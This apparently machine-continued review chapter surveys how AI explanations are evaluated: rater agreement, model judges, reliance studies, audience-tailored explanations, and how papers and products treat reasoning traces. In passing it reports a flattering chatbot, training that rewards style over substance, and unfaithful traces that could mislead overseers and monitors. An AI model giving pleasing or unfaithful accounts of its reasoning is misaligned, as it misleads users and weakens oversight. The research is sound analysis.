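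To pick it out, they trained a smaller language model on raters' yes-or-no judgments. On common-sense questions, this filter chose a unanimously acceptable explanation 59.9% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. On sentence pairs, the figures were 38.7% and 32.0%.

### Getting raters to agree

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters. If $D_o$ is the disagreement that researchers observe and $D_e$ is the disagreement they would expect by chance, then

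$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. When filtered GPT-3 explanations beat ECQA by 70.1% to 19.9%, alpha was only 0.05. Raters leaned heavily towards GPT-3 overall but hardly agreed on which items were the exceptions.

In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) tried to get steadier ratings by selecting raters and asking narrower questions. About 700 people took a qualifying test, 201 went on to trial rounds, and the researchers picked 28 of those by hand. Five of them rated each of 3,500 explanations on eight criteria, following written guidelines with examples, and the majority decided the final label.

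*Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs' Commonsense Reasoning Abilities* (Brassard, 2025) gives the agreement on each criterion. The last column shows the rank correlation between GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the human majority. The correlation is 1 if both put the explanations in the same order.

| What raters judged | Agreement between people (alpha) | GPT-4o's correlation with the majority |
|---|---|---|
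| Which answer the explanation supports | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Whether it shows how the answers differ | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Whether it is relevant | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Overall quality, 1 to 5 stars | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| How much new information it gives | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Whether it has unnecessary information | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Whether its facts are true | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Whether it is well written | 0.37 | 0.61 |

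Raters agreed less about whether the facts were true than about overall quality, although truth doesn't depend on the rater. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that a criterion is a matter of taste. The raters may have read a vague sentence in different ways.

Some of the disagreement arose because some raters were stricter than others. The strictest gave an average of 2.66 stars and the most lenient 3.72, so a comparison between two systems could be misleading if different people rated each one. Using more raters helps. The majority vote of three randomly chosen raters had a correlation of 0.89 with the majority vote of all five, though this figure is inflated because the three raters' votes also count among the five.

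Raters valued more than smooth prose. When GPT-3.5 rewrote CoS-E explanations for fluency, the share that raters called well written rose from 34% to 72%, but average overall quality rose only from 1.89 to 2.06 stars. In a statistical model that predicted the star rating from the other criteria, new information was by far the most important. Wiegreffe and colleagues found almost the opposite. Grammar had the highest correlation with acceptability, at 0.31, while new information had a correlation of 0.05. The two teams used different explanations and scales, so neither result establishes what people value in general, but "good overall" clearly doesn't mean the same thing from one study to the next.

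A rubric, a written scheme for marking, can make that meaning explicit. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, borrowed the idea from teachers. Their evaluators first write down the task, the audience and the goal, then sort each explanation into one of three types, each of which includes everything in the type before it:

| Type | What it must contain | What makes it good |
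|---|---|---|
| Commentary | An action (here, the choice of answer) and a reason | Grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness, coherence |
| Justification | Also evidence | Also plausible evidence |
| Argument | Also emotional appeals and qualifiers | Also a clear stance |

"Argument" here means a text that tries to persuade, which is narrower than the usual sense of premises offered for a conclusion. Each judgment is yes or no, and evaluation stops at the first type that fails.

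Galvan-Sosa and colleagues collected about 26,000 explanations from seven people and six language models, covering common sense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay marking. Two experts and GPT-4o evaluated 920 of them. The experts' agreement was about 0.86 on a measure that was designed for the rubric and isn't comparable with alpha.

Most explanations were justifications, and few were bad. Of the models' bad commentaries, about 97% from open models and 99% from closed ones lacked conciseness. People's bad explanations more often lacked coherence. One model, asked to identify the fallacy in an appeal to make Luke eat his dinner, repeated the question's details about sheep's brains, brussels sprouts and starving children. This repetition is a fault for the rubric's chosen audience, language-processing researchers, but it would help someone who hadn't seen the question.

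The stopping rule also affects the results. An explanation that repeats itself counts as a bad commentary even if its evidence is excellent, because the rating stops before anyone considers the evidence. That probably helps explain why the bad explanations were concentrated in the lowest type.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left fidelity to the model's internal workings out of their rubric because they wanted the rubric to work for any task. They also note that a poor explanation may reflect bad communication rather than bad reasoning. A good score is therefore evidence that the explanation suits the audience the evaluators specified, but little evidence of anything else.

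### Language models as raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly ask language models for them. Replacing one of five human raters with GPT-4o left average agreement about the same, at 0.59 instead of 0.57. GPT-4o was a worse substitute for the whole panel, with an average correlation of 0.72 with the majority. Adding it to two human raters brought their ratings closer to the full panel's, but not as close as adding a third person did (0.83 compared with 0.89).

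Brassard also tested whether judges notice changes in explanations that people notice. She edited explanations to change one quality in each, and kept the pairs where human ratings of that quality changed. In one pair, the original said that blowing air can put out a candle, and the edited version denied it. GPT-4 changed its rating for factual accuracy in only 61% of the pairs that tested accuracy, and its rating for good writing in 33% of the pairs that tested writing.

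A judge should also ignore irrelevant details. When Brassard put the instructions after the explanation instead of before it, GPT-3.5 changed 45.8% of its overall ratings. Showing GPT-4o 200 ratings by one lenient person was meant to teach it that person's standards, but the model became so generous that it gave five stars to a nearly meaningless explanation that the person had given one star.

These judges are old, and current ones are probably better. Narrower questions may also help. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* compared a small open model's judgments with those of two of the paper's authors on 664 specific requirements for reasoning traces, of the kind a rubric might list for one problem.

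The 2026 paper reports that they agreed on 89.3% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa corrects for chance in a similar way to alpha. Judging whether a trace meets a stated requirement is easier than judging whether an explanation is good, so this result doesn't show that models can now judge explanations as well as people can.

### Preference, confidence and decisions

Even when raters are careful, numerous and in agreement, their ratings may not predict how much an explanation helps them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this with 24 pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of each meal was above a given percentage, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its judgments with four photographs of meals it considered similar for half the pictures, and with a list of the main ingredients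 it had recognised for the other half.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision, and they preferred and trusted the photographs more. In another, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more. Yet they recognised the AI's errors better when they saw the photographs. One set showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce next to a plate of churros with chocolate, which makes the mistake fairly easy to see.

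People therefore preferred the wrong explanation for catching errors, much as students' favourite trace format was not the one in which they found the most mistakes. The experiments also show that outcome tests need to be chosen carefully. Simulatability tests measure how well people predict the AI's decision, but the results did not carry over to making the decision, so a high score doesn't guarantee better decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to pay attention to the explanation, while people making a decision can ignore it.

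Researchers can check readers' confidence against the facts, unlike their preferences. If a reader says that each of ten answers is 90% likely to be right and only five are, she is overconfident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately included questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got between 50% and 63% right.

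People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording to the probability the model gave its answer, so that an explanation opened with doubt when that probability was low. People's confidence came closer to the models' actual accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Newer models would get more of these questions right, which would reduce the overestimate, but there is less reason to expect that readers have stopped taking length as a sign of knowledge.

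*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured whether people relied on a model's answers. Explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Inconsistencies in an explanation reduced reliance on incorrect answers, presumably because readers who noticed them became suspicious. Editing out these inconsistencies might therefore improve ratings for clarity but remove a useful warning. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones.

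People can still be overconfident when they have source material. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanation or both. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their verdicts were wrong. They were less confident with explanations alone than with retrieved passages, whether their verdicts were right or wrong.

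### Giving one model's explanation to another

An explanation might also prove itself by leading others to the conclusion its author intended. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tried this on five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took one model's reasoning trace, had another program remove any statement of the answer, and put the rest where a second model would normally write its own trace. For a question $x$ and a trace $z$, the consistency of $k$ models is the share of pairs that give the same answer:

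$$C(x,z) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[\,l_i(x,z) = l_j(x,z)\,],$$

where $l_i(x,z)$ is model $i$'s answer. If three of five models agree and the other two each say something different, 3 of the 10 pairs match and the consistency is 0.3.

On 100 medical calculations, agreement between the models' answers was 25% without any reasoning trace and rose to as much as 66% when they shared one. On tasks where the models had to work out an instruction from examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%. Some of the new agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B solved 43% of the medical problems with its own trace but 24% with one from the smallest model. The smallest model improved from 14% to 34% when it received a trace from QwQ-32B.

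A trace that leads every model to the same wrong answer has still communicated its conclusion successfully. Training can also increase agreement between models without improving their accuracy. After Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model to solve the medical problems, other models that received its traces agreed with each other 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

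Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare ranked four kinds of trace and rated them for clarity, how easily the answer followed from the steps, and how confident they were that they had understood. Traces that produced more consistency got better ratings, and consistency seemed to predict ratings better than accuracy did.

This is only a hint, because there were just four kinds of trace. The four also led the models to correct answers at almost the same rates, 38% to 40% on average, so accuracy varied too little to predict much. Many participants lacked the medical knowledge to use the explanations, so the researchers asked for opinions instead of setting a task. If the link holds, it is between what persuades models and what people find clear. The ratings don't show whether those people would have calculated the right dose.

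### Training on ratings

Only the reader can report that an explanation missed what she meant to ask. Such reports also matter in practice because a user can close an explanation she finds tedious, while participants in an experiment have to look at it. Finding out whether the explanation helps her decide better requires a test, preferably on the decision she actually faces, and checking whether it is faithful still requires experiments on the model.

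The distinction becomes more important when developers train a system on ratings, because training looks for whatever raises them. Suppose a rating $r$ is the sum of $u$, which reflects how useful the explanation is, and $s$, which reflects style, such as length. If $u$ and $s$ are independent, follow bell curves and are measured from their averages, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_s^2}\, r,$$

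where $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are their variances. If the variances are equal, an explanation that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better in usefulness. The other point is style. A system that can lengthen its text more easily than it can improve it will do worse than this, since training will push it towards the cheaper gain.

The filter for GPT-3 is a small example of both the benefit and the risk. The explanations it chose had more new information and supported the answer better than GPT-3's default explanations, so it had learned something of substance from the raters. But the defaults were still more grammatical and, on common-sense questions, more factual. A version of the filter that was given only the explanation still found a unanimously acceptable one 47.3% of the time, compared with 30.6% for choosing at random and 59.9% for the full filter.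 This version therefore achieved more than half of the full filter's advantage over chance without being able to check whether the explanation answered the question.

Raters could not have taught the filter to prefer faithful explanations. GPT-3 was given the correct answer and asked to explain it, even when it would have chosen a different one. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it could explain answers it had not chosen about as well as those it had, and raters had no way to tell from the text which was which.

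## Experiments on fitting an explanation to its audience

A language model's explanation for a child will look different from its explanation for an expert, but it is harder to find out whether the differences suit those readers. Most researchers have measured the texts or asked judges and readers for their opinions, and only a few have looked at what readers do afterwards.

### Five levels of difficulty

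In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave 16 people, mostly from research backgrounds, a chat program with a slider that made each answer simpler or more complex. GPT-5 mini wrote each answer at five levels, for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. Thirteen participants liked having the control. When moving the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter text. But ten said the levels should differ more, and six could hardly tell level 1 from level 2 or level 4 from level 5.

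Panigrahi and August then had five models or settings write the same five levels for 98 science questions, each time working from one expert's answer. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words, information as the number of separate facts counted by GPT-4.1, and length as the number of characters. A model passed a question on a given measure only if that measure rose at all four steps between levels. This test is strict because, if the steps were independent and a model got each one right 80% of the time, it would pass only $0.8^4$, or 41%, of the questions.

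| Model | Jargon rose at all four steps (%) | Information did (%) | Length did (%) | All three did (%) | Jargon rose from level 1 to 2 (%) | Jargon rose from level 4 to 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.1 | 31.6 | 98.0 | 3.1 | 94.9 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.3 | 14.3 | 76.5 | 0.0 | 87.8 | 60.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.7 | 42.9 | 100.0 | 14.3 | 100.0 | 55.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 45.9 | 32.7 | 86.7 | 17.3 | 99.0 | 76.5 |
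| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4 | 24.5 | 99.0 | 6.1 | 99.0 | 60.2 |

The models nearly always used more jargon for a PhD student than for a college student, but they were much less consistent at the expert levels. GPT-5.1 usually used less jargon for a senior researcher than for a postdoc. In one answer, it wrote "achieving robust, high-titer expression in suitable production platforms" at level 2 but "platform selection" at level 3.

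The labels may be part of the problem. A postdoc and a senior researcher in the same field know much the same words, so a model that writes the same way for both isn't obviously wrong. Someone who moves a slider wants to see the text change, but these job titles don't specify how it should. When Panigrahi and August changed the labels to child, teenager, college student, graduate student and expert, the best pass rate for jargon rose to 79.6%, although the later steps were still harder than the first.

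### One prediction for three readers

Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, kept the facts fixed and changed only the reader. They trained small programs to predict diabetes and stroke from medical records, and used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction among the items in the record. If $f(x)$ is the program's output for person $x$ and $\phi_0$ is its baseline, then

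$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the contribution of item $i$, such as age. A positive contribution raises the output and a negative one lowers it.

Few patients could use a list of such numbers. The researchers' system, XstrAI, stores the prediction and the contributions in a fixed record. One language model plans a text for a patient, a clinician or a data scientist, and a second writes it. A third compares the text with the record and can send it back up to twice. Musicco and colleagues compared the results with those of 11 other configurations. Some produced the same text for all readers, and others only named the intended reader in the prompt.

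Three model judges matched XstrAI's three texts for each case to their intended readers and got all 208 cases right. The task was fairly easy, because a text full of SHAP values is plainly for the data scientist, one without numbers is probably for the patient, and the remaining text can be assigned to the clinician by elimination.

The judges also ranked the texts from every system. XstrAI came first for patients and clinicians, but two single prompts that named the reader beat it for data scientists. The patient texts that ranked highest for patients ranked far below average for data scientists, so no single text served everybody, at least in the judges' opinion. The judges agreed poorly on the rankings for clinicians (an alpha of 0.34 for diabetes and 0.45 for stroke, compared with 0.82 or more for the other readers).

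There is much less evidence from human readers. Fifteen people, five for each type of reader, rated XstrAI's texts on a five-point scale. Clinicians gave them 4.7 for being understandable and 4.1 for trust. The "patients", who were lay people rather than people with the illness, gave 4.2 and 3.0. A neutral score for trust isn't necessarily a failure, since the diabetes program was right only 68% of the time. But nobody rated a text from a rival system, so the claim that XstrAI does better than its rivals depends entirely on the model judges.

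Readability formulas don't establish whether an explanation fits its audience either. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the school grade a reader needs to understand a text. XstrAI's patient texts scored at grade 12, the end of high school. One of the single-prompt systems scored 10.4 for its patient texts and 8.5 for its data scientist texts, which means the patient texts were rated harder to read.

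### Guessing the intended reader

People were worse than the model judges at identifying a text's intended reader. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) had a model explain work plans for teams of robots and people on a building site and a farm. The explanations were written for AI experts, domain experts in finance or administration, or non-experts. Five computer scientists read 72 explanations and tried to identify the intended reader of each. They were right 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for the farm, compared with 33% expected from random guessing.

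Texts for non-experts were the hardest to recognise, at 36.7% and 23.3%. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that terms from the plans, such as "Pareto optimality", made them look like texts for specialists. The researchers had also combined every type of reader with every tone and level of detail, so half the texts for non-experts had a formal, technical tone. The model judges had an easier task because they were given three versions of one case side by side, so these scores don't show that models recognise an audience better than people do.

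In a separate survey, 32 people described and rated explanations. Of the 19 who received a "high detail" explanation of the building plan, 12 called it a summary. They had little basis for judging its level of detail because they had no second version to compare it with. Participants then chose the tone, detail and format they wanted and received a new text. Vázquez and colleagues report that scores rose more often than they fell among both AI experts and non-experts. But participants first rated how appropriate each feature was, and then whether it was better, so the two sets of scores don't measure the same thing.

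### Helping a child who has made a mistake

In a collection of real tutoring sessions, a tutor asked how many cookies Mike has left if he has 4 and eats 3, and the child answered 10. A novice tutor and an expert both praised the attempt, and both surely knew that the answer was 1. The novice then gave the child a point, while the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three, which gave the child a way to find the answer.

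Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to pass this skill on. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and drawn up a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o a set of 320 conversations, each with one reply from a novice and one from an expert, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. The model produced a guide with steps such as acknowledging the child's effort and asking questions that lead to the right idea.

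In the first study, GPT-4o replied to 122 mistakes using different guides, then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies written with the guide from conversations scored on average 0.25 points higher than those written with the interview framework and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies.

The second study tested whether the guides helped human readers write better replies. Cho and colleagues recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave most of them one of four guides, and had them reply to children's mistakes. After exclusions, 456 people remained. Those without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts on the average of usefulness and caring. The gap was 0.43 points with the interview framework, and it disappeared with the guide from conversations.

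The improvement was mostly in tone. The guide from conversations raised caring by 0.82 points compared with the interview framework, while the difference in usefulness could easily be due to chance. About 60% of the replies people wrote with this guide opened with a remark such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% for a guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations.

GPT-4o scored these replies too. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of the material, and their rankings agreed with GPT-4o's more closely for caring (a correlation of 0.79) than for usefulness (0.54). A reply counted as useful if it seemed likely to lead the child to correct the mistake, but nobody tested whether a child learned anything.

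The paper's title also claims more than the comparison supports. The interview framework lists about ten strategies and about ten intentions, without guidance for a beginner on which to pick. It may describe the experts' knowledge well and still be a poor guide for novices. In that case, GPT-4o did better partly because its guide suited the reader, and the result is weaker evidence of what experts can put into words. The clearest evidence that explaining is a separate skill comes from the adults without a guide, who can presumably do primary-school arithmetic but still wrote weaker replies than experts.

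### When people want a contrast

Miller's review of research on human explanation encouraged designers to make explanations contrastive, by comparing the outcome with an alternative, and selective, by citing only a few causes. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this advice on 698 people. Each person read one of six scenarios about an AI's decision and ranked six kinds of explanation. One kind listed every factor, and the others compared the case with a hypothetical change, the person's own past, or another person.

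Overall, people preferred the complete explanation and ranked it first for being understandable, useful and trustworthy. The exception was a refused loan, where they favoured being told what would have changed the result, such as a job with an income above 40,000, or how a successful applicant differed. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, a comparison with the usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation.

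Tastes also differed within the group. In written comments, 14 people objected to any comparison with others, while 17 liked comparisons with someone typical or similar.

These results fit van Fraassen's view that the contrast is part of the question, since a refused applicant probably wants to know what to change. The study is limited because its decisions were invented and its complete explanations contained more facts than most of the others, so style and amount of information changed together. It still gives designers a good reason not to make a brief contrast the default for everyone.

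### Fitting the reader and pleasing the reader

In 135 of the comments, people said they liked or disliked an explanation because of a particular factor it mentioned, often one they already believed to be decisive. One person thought unemployment was the only reason that mattered for the loan. A system trained on such preferences could learn to cite unemployment whether or not it had affected the decision.

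The system that Vázquez and colleagues built shows how this could happen. It chooses the tone, detail and format that a type of reader is most likely to accept. If readers have accepted an option $a$ times and rejected it $b$ times, the system estimates the chance of acceptance and the option's value as

$$r = \frac{a+1}{a+b+2}, \qquad \text{value} = 5 + 15\,r^{0.88},$$

with a deduction if the option doesn't suit the reader's estimated attention or understanding. In their example, AI experts had accepted explanations in paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times. After more feedback, the counts were 34 and 57. The chance of acceptance fell from 0.77 to 0.38 and the value from 16.9 to 11.3, so the system switched to a numbered list.

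Putting an explanation in a numbered list misleads nobody, but the formula has no term for truth or understanding. If developers used it to choose which reasons to give, it would drop a reason readers disliked as readily as a paragraph they disliked. The flattering chatbot that Chandra and colleagues simulated made this kind of choice.

Ratings of audience fit might not reveal that a writer was guessing which inputs mattered. In *From XAI to Stories* (2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues had models write 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. For some explanations, the models received scores for how much each input had contributed to the forecast. For others, they saw only the forecast, the inputs and the forecasting program's record of accuracy, so they could only guess which inputs mattered. Two model judges rated the texts' relevance to lay readers at 4.32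 out of 5 when the writer had scores from the SHAP method and 4.31 when it had no scores. Relevance to experts was slightly lower without the scores, at 3.78 compared with 3.97.

XstrAI's patient texts are more worrying. Musicco and colleagues had another model extract the claims from each text and compare them with the record. The patient texts preserved the direction of a factor's effect only about 70% of the time, while the texts for clinicians and data scientists almost always did. Patient texts from a single prompt preserved it 99% of the time, yet the judges preferred XstrAI's to the best of these in about 84% of comparisons. Some of the shortfall may come from vague wording such as "your weight played a part", which doesn't give a direction. Either way, the patient texts that the judges preferred conveyed less of what the program had done.

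### Checking each version against the same facts

A writer can adapt a text by changing the wording ("blood sugar" for "glucose"), the level of detail ("mostly" for a number) or the selection of facts, and every claim can still be correct. But a change of substance makes the text claim something that the facts don't support.

Selection is the least safe of the permissible changes, so a check needs two conditions. Let $F$ be the fixed facts, $C$ the claims in one version and $K$ the facts that this reader must not miss. Then

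$$F \vdash c \;\text{ for every } c \in C, \qquad\text{and}\qquad C \vdash k \;\text{ for every } k \in K.$$

The first condition excludes false and invented claims. The second excludes harmful omissions.

Suppose a program that predicts strokes gives a woman a score of 0.76, which puts her in its higher-risk group. The baseline is 0.50. Her age adds 0.22, her blood sugar 0.09 and her weight 0.03. Not having high blood pressure takes off 0.06, and her sex takes off 0.02. A data scientist could receive all these numbers. Here are three versions for the woman herself:

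- **A:** "The program put you in its higher-risk group, mostly because of your age. Your blood sugar also raised the score, and not having high blood pressure lowered it."
- **B:** "The program put you in its higher-risk group. Your weight and your blood sugar both raised the score."
- **C:** "The program put you in its higher-risk group, mostly because of your age, but also because of your blood sugar and blood pressure."

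| Fact in the record | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is in the higher-risk group | kept | kept | kept |
| Age raised the score most | kept | left out | kept |
| Blood sugar raised the score | kept | kept | kept |
| Weight raised the score a little | left out | size left out | left out |
| Blood pressure lowered the score | kept | left out | reversed |

Version A passes. Even "mostly" is easy to check, because age accounts for 0.22 of the 0.34 that pushed the score up. Version C fails the first condition. In a real case, XstrAI produced a patient text with the same kind of mistake. The text listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had lowered the score. The system's own reviewer found the mistake and sent the text back.

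Every claim in version B is true, and the woman may well prefer it, since she can do more about her weight than about her age. XstrAI's patient texts have a similar emphasis by design, moving factors that a patient can change up by 0.62 places on average and the others down by 0.31. Whether version B misleads her depends on her question. If she asked why the score was high, age belongs in $K$ and version B fails. If she asked what she could change, version B is a reasonable start, as long as it opens with "Of the things you can change". She would also need to know that the numbers describe the program's score, not how far losing weight would reduce her risk of a stroke.

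The first condition is the same for every reader, while the second depends on who is asking and why. Checking either one requires a record made before the explanation, such as an expert's answer, a work plan or a list of SHAP values. There is usually no such record when a language model explains its own answer, so the check can't catch a false account of how the model reached it.

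## How reasoning traces are used as explanations in research, products and law

Researchers, companies and courts already deal with what models write about their own answers, though they have no reliable way to check it. Their practices show which standards they apply to explanations, but not whether readers end up better informed. A researcher can rely on a misleading trace without noticing, and a company can satisfy a court with a letter that its customer misunderstands.

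### A survey of 1,000 papers

Barez and colleagues estimated how often researchers treat traces as true reports of how a model works. From the preprint server arXiv, they took papers of at least eight pages whose abstracts contained "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning". They kept the 1,000 most recent, dated from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025, and had GPT-4o sort them into five levels:

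| Level | How the paper treats traces | Share of papers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Makes no claim that they help people understand the model | 63.1 (with L1) |
| L1 | Makes such a claim only in passing, such as an adjective in the abstract | |
| L2 | Presents them to people as explanations, but no method or argument relies on them | 15.2 |
| L3 | Has a method that relies on them, for example to diagnose a model's errors | 18.6 |
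| L4 | Relies on them for safety, for example to let people oversee the model | 3.1 |

To separate the top two levels from the rest, GPT-4o had to consider which of a paper's claims would become false if someone proved that traces don't reflect the model's computation. By this test, 21.7% of the papers depend on faithful traces. Unfaithful traces are most dangerous when people act on them. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the trace reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed the trace would look for the fault in the wrong place.

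The figure of 21.7% may well be too high. GPT-4o read at most 12,000 characters of excerpts from each paper, mainly the abstract, parts of the introduction and discussion, and the text around words such as "transparency". As a check, the researchers classified 100 randomly chosen papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two classifications were within one level of each other for 80% of the papers. But GPT-4o put ten papers in the top two levels that the human annotator put lower, nine of them at L0. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o put about 22 papers in those levels, so the annotator put nearly half of them lower. The paper's false positive rate is lower, at 14.3%, apparently because it is a share of the papers that the annotator put at the bottom. The paper doesn't report how many papers GPT-4o wrongly left out of the top levels, so these figures aren't enough to correct the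 estimate.

Most of the disagreements concerned papers that use traces inside a method, such as a training reward, without claiming that the traces explain anything. GPT-4o's instructions encouraged it to label these papers L3, because they list "rewarding or verifying individual reasoning steps" as an example. But when a method rewards correct steps, it may not matter whether those steps led the model to its answer. Claude's account of carrying in 36 + 59 would have passed a check for correctness. The survey therefore seems to count some researchers who care only about the trace's argument among those who rely on it as a report of how the model reached its answer.

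L4 has a similar problem. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete trace can still help people who monitor traces for signs of bad intentions, as long as it reveals some of those intentions. Even if traces were proven to be often unfaithful, such monitoring would be less useful but would still have some value.

The share of papers in the top two levels was 40% for medicine (14 of 35), 38% for autonomous robots (14 of 37) and 23% for law and finance (3 of 13). At the overall rate, we would expect about eight, eight and three papers. Medicine and robots are therefore above average, while law and finance is about average, though one more paper would have raised its share to 31%. The researchers added automated and manual checks for these three fields. But the definition of L4 specifically includes claims that a system is safe enough for medical, legal, financial or autonomous use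 because its reasoning is visible, so some of the difference may come from that wording.

They also looked at 276 papers whose main goal was to make models understandable. Of these, 165 didn't use traces, 81 used them as a component of a method, and only 20 used them as the explanation itself. People who specialise in explaining models seem to rely mostly on other tools.

The survey ends in June 2025, about a month after Chen and colleagues published their hint tests. Barez and colleagues published the first version of their paper that July, with an estimate of about 25%. The monthly share had not fallen by June, even though Turpin and colleagues had published evidence of unfaithful traces in 2023. It would take a newer survey to find out whether researchers have become more careful since then.

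### What products show their users

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not give users the raw traces of their main reasoning models, though Anthropic and Google did until fairly recently. When Anthropic introduced visible thinking in February 2025, it warned that it did not know for certain whether the text represented what was going on in the model. By mid-2025, as Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes, its Claude 4 models returned summaries, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned full traces. Google also replaced raw traces with summaries, and VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports an outcry among developers. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic" and said that very few people read the traces in the Gemini app. If he is right, most users see only whatever explanation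 the model includes in its answer.

The companies' current rules for developers are in OpenAI's guide to reasoning models (November 2026), Anthropic's *Thinking* (November 2026) and Google's *Gemini thinking* (June 2026, before Gemini 4).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Never shown | Never shown | Never shown |
| Summary | On request | On request for the newest models | On request |
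| What writes the summary | A "summarizer" | A different model from the one that answers | Not stated |
| What the company says about its accuracy | Nothing | It preserves the "key ideas" | It gives insight into the model's reasoning |

Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, describes the summaries as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts".

Users of the Claude app can read a summary of Claude's reasoning trace in a section called "Thinking". The summary sometimes breaks off because Anthropic's safety systems have detected a risk of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, reading the summary can be valuable for verifying how Claude reached its conclusion. That claim is more confident than the warning of February 2025, although users now read a summary instead of the trace itself. Google similarly advises developers to study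 summaries to understand failures.

Anthropic's arrangement adds a step after the trace $t$. A second model, $q$, writes the summary $\sigma$ from it:

$$\sigma \sim q(\sigma \mid t).$$

The answering model never receives $\sigma$, so the summary, like a post-hoc explanation, can't have influenced the answer. The summary is a true account of how the model decided only if it represents the trace correctly and the trace represents the decision correctly.

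A hint test on summaries can't separate these two requirements. Assuming the summariser never invents a mention of the hint,

$$P(\sigma \text{ mentions the hint}) = P(t \text{ mentions it}) \times P(\sigma \text{ keeps it} \mid t \text{ mentions it}).$$

If 30% of summaries mention the hint, then 30% of traces may have mentioned it and the summariser kept every mention, or 60% may have and the summariser dropped half. The first case would require training the model differently, and the second would require fixing only the summariser. Outside researchers can't tell which happened by reading or editing the trace, because Anthropic returns the full text only in encrypted form, for developers to send back unchanged.

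A summary of a trace is a separate text with its own author, and possibly its own readers and purpose. Which ideas are key depends on what those readers want to know. A half-sentence about a professor's opinion may be trivial in a trace of several hundred steps, but it is what an auditor is looking for. In the two-part check on the stroke explanations, it would belong in $K$, the facts that this reader must not miss. The company has both texts, so it could check each summary against the trace for such omissions.

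The samples in the documentation show how different two summaries can be. Anthropic's example asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. The summary gives the whole calculation:

$$1071 = 2\cdot 462 + 147, \qquad 462 = 3\cdot 147 + 21, \qquad 147 = 7\cdot 21 + 0,$$

so the answer is 21. A teacher could check this as an argument. OpenAI's example asks for the capital of France. The summary calls Paris a well-known answer, considers adding a hint of the city's charm and settles on a clear, direct reply. It offers almost no reason to believe that Paris is the capital and mainly describes how the model chose its wording. Both texts carry the label of a reasoning summary, but one works as an argument for the answer and the other as a story about writing it.

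Anthropic has gone further in separating texts by purpose. Several of its models can write "progress updates" while they use tools, which the company describes as notes for the person watching rather than as reasoning. One example is a note that the model has found why an expired login token never gets refreshed and is about to edit a file to fix it. Developers receive a summary of each note, usually a sentence or two long. They can show these updates to users while keeping the reasoning hidden.

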